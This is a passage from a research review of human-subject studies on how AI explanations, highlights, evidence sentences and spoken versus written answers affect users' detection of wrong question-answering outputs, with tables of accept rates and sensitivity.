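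The AI sometimes boxed a wrong shape in a picture with no T, an error participants could easily catch by looking inside the box. This resembles a wrong answer whose evidence sentence plainly fails to support it. Participants caught nearly all of these boxing errors when the AI was right half the time, but significantly fewer when it was right 95 percent of the time. Errors that required searching the whole picture were much harder to catch at every level of AI accuracy.

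This result is fragile because each participant saw only two of the easy errors when the AI was 95 percent accurate. Three later experiments with less selectively recruited workers gave mixed results. In one, detection of easy errors fell from 78 to 64 percent as the AI's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In another, participants were worse at detecting easy errors when the AI was 70 percent accurate than when it was 80 or 90 percent accurate.

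Matzen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate the AI had been. Among those whose AI was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy judged 67 percent of its errors correctly, compared with 85 percent for people who estimated it correctly. Overconfidence in the AI may have made the first group search less. But participants got no feedback, so people who missed errors for other reasons would also have overestimated the AI's accuracy.

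The forecast of 84 percent may be too low for a system that is right 95 percent of the time. Matzen's participants scored 97 percent overall with an AI that accurate, better than the AI alone, because they almost never rejected a correct output. However, they could check outputs definitively, whereas a user with one sentence from Wikipedia often has to guess. Users of a mostly correct question-answering system would probably reject fewer right answers than participants in the spoken study did, but also catch fewer wrong ones. If FR fell to 5 percent and d′ stayed at 1.46, FA would rise to about 57 percent. Users would then score about 92 percent but catch only 21 of the 50 errors in 1,000 answers, instead of 33.

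Feedback may also affect how many errors people miss. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled images at 20 percent but varied the share in practice images with known answers. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the practice images were cancerous than when 20 percent were. Similarly, a study in which half the answers are wrong may keep participants more alert than a real product would, so its false-accept rates may be too low.

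Checking also takes effort, and people have less reason to check when errors are rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves this for workers who check AI output and whose pay depends only on accuracy. If the AI errs with probability p and a check catches an error with probability q, checking improves the final result with probability pq. A worker therefore has reason to check only if the reward for a correct result is at least the cost of the check divided by pq.

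For example, suppose a check takes effort that the worker values at 2 cents and catches 66 percent of errors. The necessary reward is about 6 cents when half the answers are wrong, 61 cents when 5 percent are wrong and 3 dollars when 1 percent are. It grows without limit as the share of wrong answers approaches zero. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon reached a similar conclusion in work that the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes for managers. This is theory, and it leaves out pride in one's work and fear of embarrassment. But an ordinary user isn't paid for checking and benefits only by avoiding the occasional mistake.

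### Time and confidence

Researchers often record how long users take. In the spoken study, the typical participant spent 9.4 seconds on a question with confidence alone and 24.3 seconds with an evidence sentence. Most of the difference was time spent listening to the audio. After González and colleagues subtracted the length of the recordings, the times were 6.0 seconds with confidence alone and 7.6 seconds with an evidence sentence, compared with 8.3 seconds for the bare answer. The adjusted figures are a better guide to how hard the decision was, but people using a voice assistant still have to listen to the recording.

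The extra 15 seconds per answer add up to about four hours over 1,000 answers. If the measured rates carried over to a system that is right 95 percent of the time, users who spent that extra time would catch 3 more wrong answers and reject about 85 fewer right ones. Whether that is worth four hours depends again on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Speed is hard to interpret on its own, since a user may decide quickly because the explanation was clear or because they didn't read it. Matzen and colleagues found that as the AI became more accurate, participants responded faster and also overlooked more of the easy errors.

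Users' confidence in their judgements is a poor substitute for accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for checking an AI agent's work on question-answering tasks. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes made errors without any visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed these errors, and some looked at evidence of a defect and misread it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people who knew a system was usually but not always right grew more confident in its answers after researching them online.

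### Ratings of helpfulness and trust

Asking users whether an explanation helped them is easy, but their answers are only loosely related to their performance. González and colleagues asked participants whether the responses helped them decide what to accept. About half of those who heard only the bare answer said yes. At least 80 percent did in every other condition, although accuracy in those conditions ranged from 68 to 78 percent. The ratings reflected the large gap between a bare answer and anything more, but mostly did not reflect the differences between explanations. This may be partly because each participant saw only one form and had nothing to compare it with.

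Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people compare two forms of explanation, and people gave higher ratings to the form that helped them less. Participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right about three-quarters of the time, recommended an answer. For half of the meals it showed four photographs of similar plates (an inductive explanation), and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognised (a deductive explanation).

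| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Sensitivity d′ (calculated) | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| Acceptance bias c (calculated) | −0.22 | −0.46 |

People trusted and preferred the list of ingredients, but they caught fewer errors with it. The calculated measures suggest that the list made them both more likely to accept recommendations and less able to tell good ones from bad. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two forms, so researchers who looked only at accuracy and ratings would have recommended the list.

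Explanations of either kind raised users' accuracy from 68 percent with the recommendation alone to 74 percent. But users who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 75 percent, so the improvement could have come from following the AI more often. Only 65 people saw explanations, and each saw few wrong recommendations, although a repeat of the study gave the same main results.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested the proxy task, a common shortcut in which participants predict the AI's decision instead of making their own. They gave 183 people the same kinds of meals and explanations, along with the true fat content. Participants predicted correctly 64 percent of the time with either form of explanation, and they trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar plates. A researcher who used only the proxy task would have missed the difference in performance found in the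 actual decision task and drawn the opposite conclusion about preference.

They attribute this to the proxy task forcing people to study the explanation, whereas people with a decision to make can skip it and follow the recommendation. A third study gave this idea some support. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, which also forces attention, and eight preferred the similar plates, as participants in the proxy task had.

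## Highlighting the evidence inside a passage

Highlighting marks the part of a passage that the system relied on. The user already has the passage, so there is nothing extra to read, and someone who would skip a long explanation may still notice a few coloured words. Some participants in the study by González and colleagues asked for highlights. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a small trial of an evidence-finding tool, in which one of eight participants commented that marking sentences in a long extract and matching them to parts of the answer "helps a lot".

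Highlights have done little to help people catch errors. In two experiments where people checked answers against a passage, highlighting lowered the false-accept rate (the share of wrong answers people accepted) by a few percentage points or left it about the same. In a 2025 experiment that highlighted parts of a language model's own step-by-step answers, the rate rose from 28 to 45 percent.

### Linking phrases in the question and the passage

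The largest of these experiments is the rater study in *QED*, which tested a particular way of marking up a passage. Take the question "who wrote the film howl's moving castle?" and the answer Hayao Miyazaki. The markup has three parts:

1. It selects the sentence that contains the answer, which describes "a 2004 Japanese animated fantasy film written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki".
2. It links "the film howl's moving castle" in the question to "Howl's Moving Castle" in the sentence, because both phrases refer to the same thing.
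3. What remains has to answer the question. If someone wrote and directed a film, that person wrote it.

The next sentence of the passage mentions the Diana Wynne Jones novel that the film is based on. If the system had answered "Diana Wynne Jones", the markup would have linked "the film" to "the novel", and an attentive user could have noticed the mismatch. Lamm and colleagues call this a reference error. If the system had named the film's producer instead, the link would have been correct, but the sentence would have described the wrong relationship, which is a predicate error.

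All 354 raters saw the question and the passage, with the system's answer marked. Some also saw the sentence containing the answer marked, and others saw both that sentence and the linked phrases marked. On average, each rater judged about 40 of the 100 answers, half of which were wrong.

| What the system marked | Raters | All answers judged correctly | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
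|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 121 | 67.5% | 90.4% | 55.4% (calculated) |
| Answer and sentence | 117 | 69.7% | 92.4% | 52.9% |
| Answer, sentence and linked phrases | 116 | 70.2% | 90.6% | 50.3% |

Raters caught 47.1 percent of the wrong answers when the sentence was marked and 49.7 percent when the phrases were linked as well. But the links also made them reject slightly more right answers. The sensitivity d′ from these rates is 1.17 with only the answer marked, 1.36 with the sentence marked and 1.31 with the links added. Marking the sentence may have helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones, while the links seem only to have made them slightly more likely to reject any answer.

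Lamm and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model. For a typical rater and a typical wrong answer, the log-odds of catching the error were −0.31 with only the answer marked. Marking the sentence added 0.15, and marking both the sentence and the phrases added 0.25. The corresponding probabilities are 42.3, 46.0 and 48.5 percent.

The gain of 0.25 has a standard deviation of 0.11, so it is probably real, but there is only weak evidence that adding links to the marked sentence helps. Differences between questions mattered much more. Their standard deviation was 0.90, so having an error one standard deviation easier than average helped raters over three times as much as the full markup did. By the model's estimate, the full markup also lowered the log-odds of accepting a right answer by 0.25, although the raw averages barely differ.

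The raters knew that about half of the answers were wrong, yet they accepted about 71 percent of them. This bias lowered their accuracy more than the highlights raised it. Raters who saw only the answer highlighted had a d′ of 1.17, so they could have scored about 72 percent by accepting and rejecting equally often. That is higher than the score of the raters who saw the full markup.

The software that Lamm and colleagues trained in 2020 was much less reliable than the handmade markings that raters saw. Even when it had the correct answer, only 68 percent of the links it proposed were right, and it found only 61 percent of the correct links. A current language model would probably do better, but the study doesn't show how users respond to wrong links.

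### Marking what the question needs or what the model used

In the QED study, the markings followed the system's answer, so a wrong answer came with the wrong sentence or link. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023) instead highlighted the sentences a person would need to answer the question, even when the system was wrong.

Each question in the study required information from two passages. One asked which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*, and the system wrongly answered Alicia Vikander. The passage about the film confirms that she was in it, but only a second passage shows that she is Swedish. The 95 participants each judged ten answers, three of them wrong. Those who saw only one passage accepted 61 percent of the wrong answers. Adding the second passage reduced this to 47 percent, but highlighting the crucial sentences in both reduced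 it only to 46 percent. Participants also remained just as confident in their mistaken judgements.

With so few wrong answers per person, the experiment can't rule out a change of up to about 14 points in either direction. Still, supplying the missing text had a clear effect, while Goyal and colleagues detected none from highlighting its important parts.

Highlights can also show which words influenced the model. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) used two methods that score each word's contribution to the answer. Integrated gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to each word as the input changes from blank to the full text. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network from the output, dividing the credit among the words. They highlighted the 15 highest-scoring words and compared these highlights with ones people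 had made.

| Highlighting | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Answer only | 71.7% |
| Words that people marked | 71.9% |
| Relevance propagation | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though with about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed modest effects. Participants without highlights did about as well as the best group, so the study offers no evidence that highlights helped. Four other groups judged a separate set of questions with text explanations or none. They scored 72.5 percent with no explanation, 67.5 percent with either ChatGPT's justifications or text extracted from the passage, and 76.7 percent with explanations written by people. These differences were not statistically significant either.

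Across all nine groups, participants accepted 95 percent of right answers and 48 percent of wrong ones. Because these rates are pooled, we can't tell from them whether any kind of highlight led people to accept more wrong answers, but one example shows how a highlight might. When asked what title Genghis Khan received posthumously, the model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The highlights included "posthumously declared", which comes just before the model's answer in the passage. The correct title, Khagan, was in the same sentence, but a user who looked only at the highlighted words would have seen apparent support for the wrong answer.

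Participants rated human-made highlights 1.2 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than highlights from integrated gradients. They also decided faster with the human-made highlights, but not more accurately. Pafla and colleagues suggest that less convincing highlights may have made people read more carefully. They also found that participants who trusted the AI more performed worse (a correlation of −0.38). This is partly a result of the design, because half of the answers were wrong and participants accepted too many, so more suspicious participants would tend to score higher.

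### Trivia players with a strong teammate

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, tested highlights in Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question starts with its hardest clues. Players can interrupt at any point to answer, gaining ten points if they are right and losing five if they are wrong. In the experiment, the question appeared word by word, and a computer teammate updated its suggestions every four words. The screen could show any combination of three aids:

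- the computer's ten best guesses, with scores
- evidence, which consisted of extracts from the Wikipedia pages or old quiz questions that best matched the new question
- highlights on the words that the question shared with this evidence

The analysis covers 30 experts, who competed against each other, and 30 novices from a crowdwork site, who played without opponents. Of the single aids, highlights helped experts most and evidence helped novices most. Experts gained more from seeing highlights and evidence together than the separate effects would predict, but novices didn't. Feng and Boyd-Graber suspect that experts are better at judging when they can look away from the question.

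With the aids, novices interrupted about as early as experts, despite being less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices were "too trusting" of the computer. Experts sometimes trusted it too little. In one case, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed evidence that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". This matched the question, which was about a book whose preface someone else had written, but three experts rejected the guess, perhaps because of the word "not".

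It is hard to tell from these results whether players got better at detecting errors. The computer was strong, and similar systems had beaten top trivia players, so novices could improve their scores by copying its guesses without getting better at spotting wrong ones. The main measure was whether the player's own answer was correct, and a wrong answer could come from trusting a bad guess, rejecting a good one or interrupting too early.

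In a follow-up, *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) had a model choose which explanation to show for each decision and learn from the players' results. Both experts and crowdworkers performed better, which suggests that the best explanation to show varies by decision.

### Highlighted facts in a language model's answer

In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), language models first repeat the question and tag the key facts in it. They then write a step-by-step answer and put matching tags on the phrases that use those facts. The interface shows the tags as coloured highlights.

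The researchers asked 63 students to each judge ten responses to arithmetic problems and questions about a passage, with two minutes per response. Half of the responses in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the colours, and the others saw the same responses without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
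| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Sensitivity d′ (calculated) | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Acceptance bias c (calculated) | −0.45 | −0.11 |

Highlights made students faster and more willing to accept answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With highlights, students accepted wrong answers 17 points more often and right answers 6 points more often. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published spreads imply standard errors of about 7 and 6 points respectively, so chance could easily explain the increase for right answers but probably not the one for wrong answers.

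One scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the answer as rejected, which counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a failure if it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their scores on wrong answers and lowered them on right ones.

Matching colours show that the model copied facts from the question, but they don't reveal a fact that it left out or a mistake in its arithmetic, which may be another reason students accepted wrong answers. In one answer that fooled students, the passage described three field goals that a kicker made in the fourth quarter of a football game, but the model highlighted only two of them and answered "two". In another, the model highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of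 4,097.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help because models are usually right. By their formula, highlights increase the share of answers judged correctly once the model is right more than about 75 percent of the time. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, users would judge about 82 percent of answers correctly with highlights and 78 percent without. But they would score 90 percent by accepting every answer, so the benefit comes from accepting more answers rather than detecting more errors. Per 1,000 answers, highlights would prevent about 51 false rejects and add about 17 false accepts, which would do more harm than good if a false accept is more than three times as harmful as a false reject.

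Time savings alone are weak evidence that highlights help. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) reports that 60 people took about 20 percent less time to decide whether a text contained an error when they could hover over a number to see its source. The planted errors were wrong values, which these links are well suited to expose.

Closer links between answers and evidence can also make users more sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches claims in a model's answer to claims and evidence in research papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted its answers less than answers with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface discouraged them from checking.

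Some designs highlight doubtful text instead of supporting evidence. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which marking the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct responses. Greater caution alone could explain both effects, which are the reverse of the shift Nguyen and colleagues found.

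## Sentences, passages and short summaries compared, on screen and by voice

Designers have to decide how much text to show and whether to copy it or condense it. González and colleagues compared these options in their 2021 study, the source of the Marco Polo example. When people listened, one copied sentence helped them most, while a longer passage and a summary as short as the sentence both helped much less. When people read, the passage helped at least as much as the sentence.

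### Seven groups and five predictions

The 525 participants, 75 in each of seven groups, took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Five groups listened to the system's responses, one group for each of the five forms in the Marco Polo example. Of the other two groups, one read the evidence sentence on a screen and the other read the evidence passage, both with the answer and the confidence.

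The researchers split the 120 questions into three batches of 40 and gave each participant one batch, so 25 people in each group judged each question. Because all seven groups worked on the same questions, easier questions can't explain why one group did better than another.

Listeners had to hear a recording to the end before they could accept or reject the answer, and they could replay it as often as they liked. Recordings with a summary or a sentence lasted about 15 seconds on average, and those with a passage lasted 30 to 40 seconds. About 90 percent of listeners rated the computer voice good or excellent, so unclear speech probably didn't affect the results much.

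González and colleagues made five predictions about detection accuracy:

| Prediction | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| By voice, confidence beats the answer alone | 68.1% against 57.2% (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| By voice, the sentence beats confidence | 75.6% against 68.1% (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| By voice, the sentence beats the passage | 75.6% against 70.4% (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| By voice, the summary beats the sentence | 71.3% against 75.6% (p < 0.01) | No, the sentence did better |
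| The passage works better on screen than by voice | 77.6% against 70.4% (p < 0.01) | Yes |

González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) worded the fourth prediction differently in a preprint of the same study, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. There they predicted that the summary would beat confidence alone. That prediction failed too, because the difference between 71.3 and 68.1 percent wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.4). Both versions describe their five predictions as preregistered, but only one wording of the fourth can match the filed plan, so the comparison between summary and sentence may not have been planned in advance.

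The researchers compared many pairs of groups, some of which would differ noticeably by chance, so they corrected the p-values with the Holm-Bonferroni method. This method ranks the comparisons from the smallest p-value to the largest. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. Seven groups form 21 pairs, so if the researchers tested all of them, the smallest uncorrected p-value had to be below 0.0024. Results that pass such a strict test are fairly secure, but the test can easily miss a real difference of two or three percentage points. The summary and the passage may therefore each have had a small advantage over confidence alone.

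### Accuracy, false accepts and time

| What came with the answer | Voice or screen | Detection accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted (calculated) | Typical time per question | Time without the audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Voice | 57.2% | – | – | 10.2 s | 8.3 s |
| Confidence | Voice | 68.1% | 40% | 76% | 9.4 s | 6.0 s |
| Confidence and summary | Voice | 71.3% | No significant change from 40% | – | 24.4 s | 7.0 s |
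| Confidence and passage | Voice | 70.4% | No significant change from 40% | – | 44.9 s | 9.2 s |
| Confidence and sentence | Voice | 75.6% | 34% | 85% | 24.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Confidence and sentence | Screen | 74.7% | 32% | 81% | 10.4 s | – |
| Confidence and passage | Screen | 77.6% | 30% | 85% | 16.1 s | – |

Out of 20 wrong answers, a typical participant would accept eight after hearing only the confidence, about seven after also hearing the sentence, and six after reading the passage, which was the most effective form of evidence.

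All the explanations led people to accept significantly more right answers than confidence alone did, but the spoken summary and the spoken passage didn't significantly reduce how often they accepted wrong ones. If listeners with the summary still accepted 40 percent of the wrong answers, their 71.3 percent accuracy means they accepted about 83 percent of the right ones, up from 76 percent with confidence alone.

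These results for right and wrong answers are less secure than the accuracy results. According to the preprint, the researchers preregistered predictions only about accuracy, not about false accepts or speed.

Reading was much faster than listening. People who read the evidence sentence took about as long per question as people who heard only the answer, and they judged 75 percent of answers correctly, compared with 57 percent. People given the passage took 16 seconds on screen and 45 by voice. Most of that difference came from the length of the recording, but even after subtracting the audio time, people who heard the passage took the longest to decide.

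On screen, participants took about 6 seconds longer per question with the passage than with the sentence, and their accuracy was 2.9 points higher. By voice, the passage added about 21 seconds per question, and accuracy was 5.2 points lower than with the sentence.

### Why the passage worked worse by voice

With the evidence sentence, people judged answers about equally well by voice (75.6 percent) and on screen (74.7 percent). Listening therefore didn't make them worse at judging answers in general, though they did worse when there was more to listen to.

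González and colleagues cite earlier research comparing listening with reading. A reader can skip ahead, slow down or go back to a phrase, while a listener hears every word in order at a fixed pace. Listeners tend to remember less. They can replay a recording, but in one study of language learners, some gained less from hearing a text again than from rereading it.

In the Marco Polo passage, the first of the four sentences confirms the answer, so a reader can stop there and accept it. A listener had to hear all four before the buttons became available, and remember the first one until then.

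Participants' opinions about length fit this explanation. More than 85 percent of those who read the passage thought its length was right, compared with 30 percent of those who heard it. According to the preprint, nearly 65 percent of listeners found it too long. In their written comments, 78 percent of the listeners who made a usable suggestion asked for shorter responses.

The preprint also cites research on classroom listening, which found that people concentrate best on recordings of 30 seconds to two minutes. The passages lasted 30 to 40 seconds, within that range. González and colleagues argue that the best length is probably shorter for people using a voice assistant, who may be on the move or distracted. Their participants were doing a paid task at a computer, with a bonus for good judgement, so someone asking a smart speaker while cooking might do even worse with a long passage.

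The evidence that longer text is better on screen is much weaker. The passage beat the sentence by 2.9 points, a difference that González and colleagues report as far from significant (p < 0.4). The margin of error on that difference would have been about 2.3 points in either direction if all 2,700 judgements in each group had been independent, and it was wider because they were not. The results are therefore compatible with no advantage for the passage, or with one of five points or more.

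The paper concludes that the best explanation changes with the medium. The averages fit this conclusion, with the sentence doing best by voice and the passage doing best on screen. But the reliable finding is only that a long passage that works well on screen loses much of its value when read aloud.

### Why the summary worked worse than the sentence

The summary scored 4.3 points lower than the sentence. González and colleagues had expected it to do well because it gave the main point of the sentence, plus useful details from the rest of the passage, in the same 15 seconds.

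They explain this with time-based resource sharing, a theory of working memory in which people keep information in mind by repeatedly returning their attention to it. New information competes for the same attention, so the mental load depends on how much there is to process in the time available. In the Marco Polo example, the summary gives a reason for the cancellation where the copied sentence gives a date. The listener therefore has more to work out in the same time, and less attention left for checking whether the text answers the question.

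Length ratings give this account some support. Participants rated the summary as too long more often than the sentence, even though the recordings were equally long. In written comments, 52 percent of usable responses about the summary asked for something shorter, compared with 22 percent for the spoken sentence. But there were only 175 usable comments across the seven groups, or about 25 per group, so roughly a dozen people asked for a shorter summary and five for a shorter sentence.

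Decision times don't support the idea that the summary was harder to process. If it was, people might have needed longer to decide after hearing it, but they took 7.0 seconds, compared with 7.6 seconds for the sentence. The difference is too small to mean much, and people who feel overloaded may also give up and guess quickly.

Other explanations are also possible. The system introduced the copied sentence with "I found the following evidence" and the summary with "I summarized evidence". Some listeners may have paid less attention to a summary, or trusted it less, because they knew it wasn't the original text. Rewriting could also have removed wording that would have exposed an error, or joined separate facts into a smoother account that made a wrong answer sound plausible.

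González and colleagues did not test the summary on screen, so their result applies only to summaries that people hear. Such a test would have helped to separate these possibilities. If working memory was the problem, the summary should do better on screen, as the passage did, because people can reread it. If people distrust summaries, or if condensing removes useful wording, the summary should still do worse than the sentence.

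Summaries written by a language model might also do better or worse than these handwritten ones, in which the researchers tried to fit extra information into a fixed length. A summary with only the information the question required could be easier to follow than the copied sentence.

The task gave summaries little chance to be useful. Each one condensed a single passage, and the copied sentence was usually enough to confirm a right answer because the researchers had filtered out right answers with irrelevant evidence. Summaries are more useful when the evidence is spread over several documents that would take too long to hear in full, and González and colleagues suggest testing them in that setting. Participants might welcome summaries of several documents, since between 15 and 44 percent of the usable comments in each explanation group asked for more than one source.

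Later studies with on-screen text haven't filled this gap. Pafla and colleagues found that participants were equally accurate with ChatGPT's justifications and with extracted text. But the groups were small, and the justifications were written to support the system's answer, whereas a neutral summary wouldn't be.

*Trust Me on This* (2026) describes a study of written responses from a system that retrieves documents and composes an answer from them. Participants rated how much they trusted each response before and after seeing an explanation. The explanations were supporting passages, links from individual statements to their sources, or relevant aspects of the topic that the response had left out. Sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions, and trust didn't always match the quality of the response. The study measured trust rather than error detection, and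 because the copied text supported a newly written answer, it can't show which of the two people are better at judging.

### Missing comparisons

No group read the answer on screen with only a confidence figure, so González and colleagues compared the two on-screen groups, who read evidence, with people who heard the confidence figure. The drop in false accepts from 40 percent to 30 percent could be due to the passage, reading instead of listening, or both.

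The size of this problem depends on whether a voice makes a short answer more convincing. "I am 41 percent confident that the answer is two" is easy to follow whether heard or read, so working memory shouldn't matter much. But if people are more inclined to believe a voice, readers given only the confidence figure might have accepted fewer than 40 percent of the wrong answers, and the study would then overstate how much the on-screen text helped.

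The groups with evidence also got the title of the Wikipedia article, which the confidence group didn't. A title alone can give someone good reason to reject an answer, for example if they asked about one television series and the article is about another. No group got the title without the text, so part of the benefit of the evidence sentence could come from the title.

Participants also judged answers to other people's questions. Someone who asks their own question often knows what they meant and roughly what a sensible answer would look like, which may help them notice a bad one. They can also reject an answer and search again, but the preprint points out that this takes time and effort, which the experiment left out.

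The wrong answers came from a 2020 retrieval system, and current systems make other kinds of mistakes. Long spoken passages should still be hard to follow with newer systems, because the difficulty comes from how people listen. The exact false-accept rates are much less likely to apply to them.

### Spoken explanations from a system that is always right

*Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) seems at first to contradict the finding that voice makes longer explanations less useful. In the study, 375 people rated claims from two fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 (not credible) to 100 (credible). Each person rated four claims, one from each quarter of the scale, and a rating was correct if it fell in the claim's quarter. Random ratings would be correct about a quarter of the time.

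A control group saw only the claims. The other groups also received the output of a fact-checking system, which included the probability that each claim was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of those sources. They received this output as text, audio, charts or a combination of these.

| Format | People | Ratings in the right quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 80 | 34.1% |
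| Charts | 57 | 38.6% |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 61 | 49.6% |
| Charts and audio | 57 | 55.3% |
| Audio | 58 | 55.6% |

Audio had the highest average, but its 8.4-point lead over text could be due to chance because the groups were small. Robbemond and colleagues compared each format's accuracy only with the control group's.

The system in Robbemond and colleagues' study was always right, so higher accuracy shows only that people followed it more closely. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study incorrect predictions.

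The task was also easier to follow by ear. The spoken explanation gave the system's verdict first, then the probability, and a listener could ignore the rest. In the 2021 study, by contrast, participants had to compare the spoken text with the question and decide whether it supported the answer.

Explanations mainly persuaded people to believe credible claims. Every format except charts alone moved ratings significantly closer to the truth for the more credible half of the claims, but only charts with text did so for the less credible half. Robbemond and colleagues suggest this is because people in the control group were already sceptical, which left more room for improvement on credible claims. Participants also learned to agree with the system, as the share of correct ratings rose from 35.5 percent on the first claim to 63.2 percent on the fourth.

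### Whether people question a voice less

Two later papers, both from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute, did include answers with errors. They measured how credible people found an answer but did not ask them to accept or reject it.

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, gave about 400 people six short answers each, half of which contained false information. One answer recommended feeding a wolf. Half of the participants read the answers as search results, and the others heard a smart speaker say the same words. On a seven-point scale, errors lowered the average credibility rating by 0.63 points among readers but only 0.31 among listeners. When Gaiser and Utz repeated the experiment with another 398 people, the drops were 0.60 and 0.38.

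They also varied whether the answer named a source. In both experiments, listeners rated unsourced answers about the same as answers credited to a reputable source. Readers rated unsourced answers lower in the first experiment but not in the second. The listeners' ratings make it somewhat less likely that the mention of Wikipedia explains why the spoken sentence helped in the 2021 study, although an article's title can also help people check whether the article covers the right subject.

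Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared three formats in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. In two experiments with 1,222 people in total, participants read a static encyclopedia entry, watched a chatbot type out the same text, or listened to a voice assistant say it. Some errors were factual, while others were contradictions that people could notice without knowing the subject, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

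In both experiments, listeners were worse than readers of the static text at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. In the first experiment, people did better with the chatbot than with the voice and about as well as with static text. In the second, they did worse with it than with static text and about as well as with the voice. Anderl and colleagues think that listening makes errors harder to spot and that a conversational style makes people less critical.

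In general, participants rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they found individual statements more credible when they came from a voice assistant. They also found the spoken answers harder to process, which fits the working-memory account, but reported no difference in mental effort.

These two papers support each other less than two independent ones would, because Sonja Utz worked on both and they share some topics. Their participants received no evidence separate from the answers. The errors were inside answers several sentences long, so listeners had to notice them while listening. In the 2021 study, people who heard an evidence sentence had one short text to compare with one question, which may be why voice did no harm there.

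Rereading may not be the only advantage of text. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,165 people used a simulated chatbot that showed its replies as text, either with or without speaking them aloud. People rated the information as more accurate when they also heard it. If a voice itself makes answers more believable, the missing on-screen baseline in the 2021 study matters more. However, the experiment measured how accurate the information seemed, and higher ratings are a problem only if they extend to wrong answers.

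*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* (2026) is more favourable to voice, concluding that voice explanations help people calibrate their trust but are somewhat less efficient. This conclusion comes from a simulation based on a theoretical model, with no human participants, so it is weak evidence compared with experiments in which listeners noticed fewer errors.

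### Changing what listeners hear

González and colleagues suggest avoiding long recordings by giving a short answer and letting listeners ask for more detail. Gaiser's doctoral thesis also recommends interactive tools for checking answers. But such tools help only people who decide to use them, and Gaiser found that smart speaker users rarely question the answers they get, according to IWM's *Hearing is Believing?* (2026).

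The voice could also signal doubt. In the 2021 study, half of the participants who heard only the answer and made a usable suggestion wanted the voice to change with the system's certainty. About 30 percent wanted this even when the system stated its confidence as a number.

In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), people listened to a computer read back its transcription of speech and tried to catch mistakes. They detected 12 percent more errors, in relative terms, when the audio slowed down only where the transcription had low confidence scores than when all of it was slower. They also took 11 percent less time to listen and decide.

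People checking a transcription often know what the speaker meant to say, so a word spoken more slowly shows them where to compare. A slower or more hesitant voice could also make people more cautious about an answer to a question, but they usually don't know the correct answer, so they would still need evidence to find out whether the one they heard was wrong.

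## Explanations written by language models compared with the source text

People decide faster when they read a language model's explanation than when they read the source text. In the two main experiments that compared explanations with source text, people judged about as many items correctly with either one. But they caught fewer of the model's mistakes when they read its explanations. In a 2026 experiment, people shown model-written explanations accepted about 60 percent of wrong answers, while people shown paragraphs copied from the source accepted about 19 percent.

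### Checking claims with ChatGPT or with Wikipedia

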